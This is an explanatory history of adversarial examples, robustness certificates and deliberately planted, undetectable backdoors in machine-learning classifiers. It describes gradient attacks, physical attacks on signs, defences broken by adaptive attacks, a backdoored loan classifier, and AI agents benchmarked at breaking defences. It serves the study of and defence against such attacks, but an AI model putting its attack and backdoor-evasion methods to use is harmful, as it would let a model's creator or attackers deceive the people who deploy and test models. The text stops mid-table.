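# Adversarial examples and the limits of certifying a classifier that may hide a planted flaw

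## What adversarial examples, robustness certificates and backdoors are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives it the wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of an altered picture of a panda that people can't tell from the original but that the classifier no longer labels "panda". The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who built such an input from every image they tried, on every network they studied. Since then researchers have developed stronger attacks and many defences. From 2017 onward they have also produced robustness certificates, which are proofs that a particular classifier keeps its label when a particular input changes a little.

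A backdoor is a flaw that the creator of a classifier plants on purpose, together with a secret that activates it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a creator can plant one that no efficient test will find. Their result puts robustness certificates in doubt and raises the main question for the rest of this history, which is whether anyone can certify that a classifier is robust when it may contain a flaw that only its creator can use.

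### Classifiers, weights and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function. Szegedy and colleagues write an image classifier as $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, which takes $m$ pixel values and returns one of $k$ labels. The loan classifier in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* takes credit reports and income histories and returns "approve" or "deny". The function's output for a given input depends on its weights, adjustable numbers of which a large network has millions or billions. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples with known labels, computing a number (the loss) that measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

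A toy classifier that labels images of handwritten digits as "3" or "7" can illustrate most of what follows. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it consists of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. The decision boundary is the set of images whose total is zero, and an image that crosses it changes label. Suppose an image of a 3 has a total of 1.0.

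### Measuring a change

The field mostly uses two norms to measure how slight a change is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If someone changes four pixels by 0.03, −0.03, 0.01 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.044.

The choice between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can affect how much larger one perturbation is than another, and even which is larger. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.03 has ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 0.84. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 in both. The second change is only a little larger than the first in ℓ2, but more than thirty times as large in ℓ∞.

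The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A common budget for colour images is 8/255 per pixel in ℓ∞, or eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. The definition needs such a limit because anyone can change a classifier's answer by substituting a picture of something else. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case". A norm only approximates what people would call the same picture. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that small rotations and shifts of an image fall outside the usual norm limits, though a person hardly notices them.

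### Attacks, robust accuracy and certificates

An attacker who knows the toy classifier's weights and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 can darken every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. (For simplicity, this ignores that pixels cannot go below 0 or above 1.) Each change lowers the total by only 0.0015, but all 784 together lower it by 1.18, from 1.0 to about −0.18, and the classifier outputs "7". Belyaeva and colleagues derive the general result that the most an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change a weighted sum is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

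The same rule yields a certificate for this image with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.025. With that budget, the total can shift by at most 0.98, which leaves it at 0.02 or more, so no change within the budget can turn the image into a "7". Nobody can read the worst case for a deep network off its weights like this, and computing certificates for deep networks has become a separate research subject.

Without a certificate, one can test a classifier by attacking it and measuring its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If it labels 9,400 of 10,000 images correctly before the attack and 5,000 after, its accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy can overestimate robustness, because a better attack may later lower the 50% to 10%. A certificate holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but certification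 can underestimate robustness, since failing to find a proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. Each certificate covers one input and one radius, and it guarantees only that the label stays the same within that radius, even if the label is wrong.

### What held-out testing misses

Clients normally check a classifier on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but which the trainer did not use. This is a good way to measure the error rate on data from that source. If the classifier makes no errors on 10,000 random held-out examples, the client can be 95% confident that its error rate on such data is below about 0.03%.

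But that describes an average over the inputs that tend to turn up. The classifier could be wrong on every input that almost never turns up, and the average would barely change. An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list this as a limitation of supervised learning itself, because performance means the fraction of mistakes in testing, while the inputs in actual use follow a different distribution.

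In the toy classifier, random changes to the pixels have far less effect than chosen changes of the same size. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to brighten or darken each pixel by 0.03. Most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. Flipping the label takes a move of 1.0, about 24 times as much, so a tester who tries random changes will in practice never see a flip. An attacker who knows the weights can find one immediately, still changing each pixel by only 0.03.

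Real networks behave similarly. Szegedy and colleagues took a small digit-reading network with two hidden layers and computed changes to images specifically to fool it. These changes averaged 0.058 per pixel and made the network misread every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused an error rate of 0%. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of inputs that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Belyaeva and colleagues consider this unsurprising because ordinary training minimises average loss, which does not account for an adversary.

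### The bank and its loan classifier

The discussion so far has assumed an honest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues ask what happens when the trainer cheats, using a bank as their running example. Training takes expertise and a lot of computing power, and the bank may lack either, so it hires a provider, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or denies loans. The classifier's inputs are the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. When the classifier arrives, the bank tests it on held-out applications. This test is easy to run, so Snoogle will find it hard to lie about accuracy.

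Snoogle can also build the classifier so that the right tiny edit to any application always gets it approved. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service on the side. A customer who was going to ask for $20,000 learns to ask for, say, $20,013 instead, and gets the loan. To the bank this looks like any other application. Honest customers practically never make the right edit by accident, so the held-out test had almost no chance of revealing the flaw.

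The hidden mechanism is the backdoor, and the secret needed to work out the right edit is the backdoor key. Whoever holds the key can take any input and any desired output and quickly compute a nearby input on which the classifier gives that output. The key need not be a fixed pattern, so Snoogle's edit could be different for every customer. In many earlier attacks the key was a fixed pattern. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a square of white pixels that produces the attacker's chosen label when it appears in an image.

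People who don't outsource training may still use a stranger's classifier. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point to public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish or download a trained model. The downloader cannot see how the model was trained and must judge it from its weights.

### Flaws anyone can use and flaws that need a key

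If the bank's classifier would correctly deny a loan application but approves it after a small edit, the edited application is an adversarial example. It differs from other adversarial examples in where it came from and who can find it.

Ordinary adversarial examples arise unintentionally in honest training, where the trainer runs the procedure the client asked for without tampering. Any outsider with access to the classifier can search for them. Sometimes even access is unnecessary, because Szegedy and colleagues found that some inputs built to fool one network also fool others trained on entirely different data. A planted flaw, by contrast, is deliberate and meant for the key holder. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, described its aim in TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) as studying issues "that do not arise by accident, but with malicious intent".

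A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input than a naturally occurring adversarial example needs. For an input made of $d$ numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put the change needed at around $\sqrt{d}$ for the natural example and around $d^{c}$ for their backdoor, where $c$ is a small positive number the attacker chooses. If $d$ is a million and $c$ is 1/4, these are roughly 1,000 and 32. The $\sqrt{d}$ estimate rests on a geometric argument about high-dimensional inputs, so it is a rough guide and may not hold for any one network.

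For the bank, the difference in who can find the flaw matters more than the difference in size. The bank can hire experts to attack the classifier, but they may fail despite a good-faith effort because they do not have the key. Robust accuracy reflects only the attacks somebody tried, so a classifier could score well and still have, right next to every input, an adversarial example that only the key holder can find.

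### Efficient tests and the guessing game

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable must account for any test the tester might choose. Cryptographers make such proofs possible by limiting the tester's computing time and defining detection as a game.

A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter that in this setting the backdoor's creator chooses. At $n = 100$, a test that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million of them, which takes about a millisecond at a billion steps per second. A test that takes $2^n$ steps would run for about 40 trillion years at the same speed. A proof that no efficient test can detect a backdoor relies on a hardness assumption, the unproved premise that a particular mathematical problem has no efficient algorithm. The proof shows that an efficient test that detected the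 backdoor would give an efficient way to solve that problem.

The game itself goes as follows. A referee tosses a coin in secret. On heads the referee trains a classifier honestly, on tails the referee trains one with a backdoor, and either way the tester receives the result and must say which it is. The tester's advantage measures how far it beats chance:

$$\Big|\Pr[\text{says "tampered"} \mid \text{tampered}] - \Pr[\text{says "tampered"} \mid \text{honest}]\Big|$$

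A tester that labels 60% of tampered classifiers and 50% of honest ones as "tampered" has an advantage of 0.10, and is right 55% of the time if the two kinds are equally common. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect detection gives 1. Honest and tampered classifiers are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester's advantage is negligible, meaning it falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$ once $n$ is large enough.

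An experiment cannot establish a claim about every efficient tester. Choudhary and colleagues ran three existing detectors against their own backdoor for image classifiers, and the mean advantage was 0.12. The three detectors did poorly, but this doesn't show how a fourth would do. The paper therefore also gives a proof that covers all efficient testers, provided its hardness assumption is true.

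The outcome also depends on the tester's access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the two standard cases. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box tester can see everything, including all the weights and the training data, so a backdoor that survives white-box testing also survives black-box testing. In the security literature and the NIST taxonomy, "white-box" and "black-box" usually describe how much the attacker knows, but in work on undetectable backdoors they describe the tester's access.

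A still stronger notion of undetectability requires that no tester succeed, however much computing time it has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims this for its construction. The 2022 backdoors do not have this property, although Vassilev and colleagues call them "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that they do. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result only against efficient testers.

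The game also shows a limit on certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, a tampered version produces classifiers with one near every input, and the two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable. An efficient program that certified the honest classifiers and rejected the tampered ones would win the guessing game almost every time, which would contradict that assumption. Any efficient certifier that looks only at the finished classifier must therefore treat the two kinds alike, so it either certifies some classifiers that the key holder can manipulate at will or rejects classifiers that are perfectly robust.

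## 2013 onward: attacks on classifiers and the defences that failed or held

### From spam filters to image networks

Spammers were altering messages to get past classifiers long before 2013. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another filter. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could beat linear filters by inserting "good words". A linear filter works like the toy digit classifier. Each word has a weight, and the filter blocks a message if the weights add up to more than zero. If "lottery" has weight 3 and "meeting" has weight −1, a spammer can cancel out one "lottery" by adding "meeting" three times.

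*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes how attacks on PDF malware detectors ended many researchers' hope that nonlinear classifiers, whose decision boundaries can curve, would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov presented a detector for malicious PDF files that they expected to resist evasion. Biggio, Corona and colleagues then showed, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013 and posted online in 2017), that a simple attack could easily evade PDF malware detectors, including ones built on neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that their own detector could be evaded.

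The attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score, which is a list of how quickly the score rises as each input number rises. The attacker computes the gradient, moves the input a little in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score, and repeats. The attacker doesn't need the real detector's weights. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the same group reported that an attacker can train a surrogate classifier on similar data, use it to work out the changes, and reliably evade the original.

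Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep image networks with changes that people could hardly see. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Finding the smallest such change exactly is hard, so they instead minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$, which balances the size of the change against how far the network is from answering $l$, and searched for a value of $c$ at which the attack worked. They altered ordinary pictures so that AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, labelled them "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

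### Three gradient attacks

That optimisation was slow. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $L(\theta,x,y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On the toy digit classifier, this is the attack from the previous section.

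In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the step size is 2, and a pixel starts at 100. Five upward steps would take it to 110, but the projection brings it back to 108. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may restart several times, since different starts can lead to different adversarial examples.

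In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner went back to looking for the smallest change, but they swapped the loss for a direct comparison of the network's scores. In its simplest form, their attack solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(Z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The second term is positive as long as the correct label leads, and falls to zero once another label catches up.

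Replacing the usual loss with the score gap matters because the usual loss can have a gradient of zero. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 200 and "dog" a score of 20. The probability of "dog" is then about $10^{-78}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient also become zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. The score gap is still 180, and an attack can follow its gradient to shrink it. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, inflated scores in this way and looked robust until Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated it.

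### Transfer, and attacks on deployed and physical systems

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can build adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They built examples against each of six models and fed them to the other five, where error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Random noise of the same average size caused a 5% error rate on the classifier that was fed those examples. Between the two deep networks, the rate was 20% in one direction and 7% in the other.

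*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of machine learning models, and even between networks that do different tasks, such as outlining objects and detecting them. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues relied on transfer to attack a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted online. They could only submit images and read the labels that came back. They trained a substitute on those labels, and 84% of the adversarial examples they built on it fooled MetaMind's classifier.

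Physical objects are harder to attack, because a small rotation or a change in the light can undo a perturbation computed for one fixed image. Anish Athalye and colleagues got around this in 2017 by optimising the average result over many simulated viewing conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture that made one of Google's image classifiers label it "rifle" in 82% of their photographs. The same year, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained classified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 85% of video frames from a moving car. Both teams knew the weights of the network they attacked.

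The security company McAfee put a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign and caused a driver-assistance camera used in older Teslas to read a limit 50 mph too high. Nick Frosst of Google Brain has objected that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can much more easily take the sign down. His objection seems right for vandals, but it doesn't apply to spam, malware or loan applications, where the attacker already supplies the input.

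### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version of this in 2013, and it cut a small digit network's ordinary test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%. But building the examples was too slow for regular use, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into an optimisation problem with two levels:

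$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change within the budget that hurts the network most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights for which even that worst change does little harm, on average over the training data. One iteration goes like this:

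1. Draw a small batch of training images, say 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, for instance for seven steps.
3. Compute the network's loss on the altered images, using their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The weights have changed, so the old adversarial examples are out of date and the next iteration has to build new ones. With seven PGD steps, each iteration takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

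PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the trainer knows that the network resists the changes PGD found but has no guarantee about those PGD missed. A useful side effect of adversarial training is that adversarial examples transfer less well between two networks trained this way than between two ordinary ones.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so defences should be compared under the same one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at least one of which doesn't use gradients. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The 2026 figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard. The budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm.

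| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best as of July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best as of July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

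ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and although the budget there is half as big, the best network still fails on more than a third of the images. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel puts the best undefended networks at 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above the most robust ones.

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so both records are about two years old. They come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added one operation to the best adversarially trained networks. Wherever a value inside the network is close to its average over the training data, the operation replaces it with that average. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

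There is some reason to be careful with the last two or three points, because the new operation outputs a constant close to the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to training, but it can also make a gradient attack fail on a network that is no more robust than before. AutoAttack's gradient-free part offers some protection against this, but an attack designed for this operation might still undo some of the gain. If the whole gain vanished, the underlying networks would still have their 73.71% and 59.56%.

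### Obfuscated gradients

Many other defences have lost nearly all their robust accuracy under a better attack. In late 2020 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard included four published defences with a robust accuracy below 1.5%, although their accuracy without an attack was around 90%. The most common reason is that the defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this "obfuscated gradients" in 2018, and others call it gradient masking.

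Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying an image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the original pixels is zero. PGD doesn't move, and the defender reports high robust accuracy. But an attacker can still fool the classifier by pushing enough pixels into a different brightness level. Defenders have also produced useless gradients by adding randomness, which changes the gradient's direction on every run, or by inflating scores, as defensive distillation did.

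Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way to overcome each. If a defence contains a step like rounding, the attacker runs it normally when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, such as one that returns its input unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, much as the makers of the turtle averaged over viewing angles. They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and broke six completely and one partly.

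Defenders responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. This is the right idea, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, many of which had been evaluated this way. Defenders who want their defence to work may not try very hard to break it. By early 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to a count in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

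### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes one such failure in unusual detail. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, predicts the label from several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax that ignores extreme scores. It seemed promising because it did well against AutoAttack without adversarial training, and because cat-like features appeared when its designers ran an unlimited attack towards "cat" from a blank image, as happens with robust networks.

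Zhang and colleagues first tested the original attack on a network whose last layer they had rebuilt so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack step by step, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 test images.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
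| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + build the examples on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average the gradient over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further standard tricks, such as a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while building the adversarial examples, then restoring it to test them, caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the rule had been masking the gradient. None of the steps needed a new idea, and Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known techniques carefully.

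The first version of this re-test gave wrong results because a bug let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals.

Some image defences have done better. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. One of them, built on a compression model called Hyperprior, masks its gradients, and its robust accuracy collapses under adaptive attacks. Defences whose reconstructions look more like real photographs lost only a little robust accuracy under the same attacks. These results come from the paper's own evaluation, and the record of earlier defences suggests waiting for independent tests.

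Changing the norm can make an evaluation weaker without anyone noticing. Some attackers limit how many pixels they change but not how much each one changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks of this type on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. At the usual budgets, two well-known attacks failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as a stronger set of attacks did. Someone who ran only the two weaker attacks would greatly overestimate the networks' robustness.

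### AI agents that break defences

Re-testing a defence is mostly careful routine work, so an AI system might be able to do it. AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in March 2025, is a benchmark that measures this ability. They started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and narrowed these to 211 defences with public code. They got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 working implementations, and added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

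An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return the images changed by no more than a set limit. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half. They warn that this result is not definitive, because their version of the defence may have poor settings.

In March 2025 the best agent on the real defences, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51, or 21%. It got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form and could compute usable gradients for 22. The fast gradient sign method then worked on 13, and PGD on 11. The agent never found the fix for a defence with obfuscated gradients. It made no progress on 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, where the models kept calling functions that didn't exist.

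The scores had risen by July, when the conference version of the benchmark paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. The best single model they mention, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. Much more capable models have come out since, so these numbers are probably a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. An agent that could reliably re-test a defence would make evaluation much cheaper, since an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the March tests.

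Better attackers, human or automated, can only lower a robust-accuracy figure. Zhang and colleagues write that defences supported only by experiments "all end up broken without exception", apart from those based on adversarial training. Nine years of failed attempts to break adversarial training are good evidence that it works against the attacks people know how to write, but a certificate has to come from analysing the network itself.

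## 2014 onward: explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Some attribute them to training methods, which could be changed. Others attribute them to the data or to high-dimensional space itself, in which case a fully robust classifier may be impossible.

### Linearity

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear. As with the toy digit classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker can move a linear score by the budget $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For $n$ weights of average absolute size $m$, that is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. If each weight has size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the attacker can move the score by 0.01 when there are ten weights and by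 1 when there are 1,000.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, a single step along the gradient should fool it. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the one-step attack caused an error rate of 99.9% on a linear classifier and 89.4% on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which doesn't fit the earlier view that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

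Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on a deep network and tested two other classifiers on them. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network's average confidence in its mistakes was also only 1.2%, but such networks generalise poorly.

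*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial example would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. This refutes the literal version, but a score can still rise fairly steadily across many regions, which is enough for a one-step attack to work.

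The formula $\varepsilon m n$ also assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows. Doubling an image's resolution gives four times as many pixels, but if each weight is divided by four, the classifier is no easier to attack than before. So a large number of inputs can't fully explain adversarial examples.

### High-dimensional geometry

A second explanation is that almost every input lies close to the decision boundary, however one draws the boundary. Suppose a coin toss makes each of $d$ pixels black or white, and a classifier outputs "A" if more than half are white. With 10,000 pixels, the number of white ones is typically within about 50 of 5,000, so changing about 50 pixels, or half a percent of the image, flips the label. The number of changes needed grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the image as $d$ increases. Isoperimetric inequalities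 show that no other way of dividing the space in half would put typical images much farther from the boundary.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images, and draw a random image from that class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an attacker can make it do so by changing at most $k$ pixels, is at least

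$$1-2U_c\,e^{-k^2/d}$$

Here $U_c$ measures how tightly the class is concentrated, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole space. With $U_c = 1$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 200$, the bound is 96%. The $\sqrt{d}$ estimate for natural adversarial examples, which counts changed pixels, comes from this kind of argument. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance doesn't grow with $d$. For evenly spread images, a change of size 1 is enough more than 99.9% of the time, whereas two random images with 10,000 pixels are about 41 apart.

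For natural images, the bound depends on $U_c$, which can be enormous. Suppose every pixel in a class of 784-pixel images stays within a band covering half the brightness scale. Then $U_c$ is $2^{784}$, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the attacker is allowed to change more than 650 of the 784 pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension in determining how easily a classifier can be fooled. They considered MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles, but so does the ℓ2 norm of the image, so the extra dimensions make little difference. The enlarged digits have 3,136 pixel values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence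 and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that key assumptions of the geometric theories fail in experiments, and suggests that geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the geometry to random noise, which avoids assumptions about how images are distributed. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, and let $\mu$ be the fraction of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For at least half of the copies, the distance to the nearest error is then at most

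$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the classifier gets one copy in a million wrong, this distance is about 0.48. For a photograph made of 150,528 numbers, the noise itself moves the image by about 39. A tester who tries 10,000 noisy copies will probably see no error, although there is one very close to most of them. This is a convincing account of how rare errors can also be nearby errors, but it doesn't explain why the classifier makes errors in noise in the first place.

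Other geometric results concern the network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a standard type for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reaches a similar conclusion. But training changes the random weights it starts from, so results like these can't rule out a robust trained network.

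### Predictive but fragile features

Neither linearity nor geometry gives adversarial perturbations any meaning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations contain real information about the wrong label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

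$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the label, but a small change to the input can stop it from helping. For example, it might be a faint texture that appears in most photographs of cats but is easily erased. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, so a network will learn the texture along with the cats' ears.

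They tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target label and compute a small change (at most 0.5 in ℓ2) that makes the network give that label.
3. Save the changed image under the target label. To a person, almost all the labels now look wrong.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

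They also did this with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. Random guessing would score about 10% on either dataset.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
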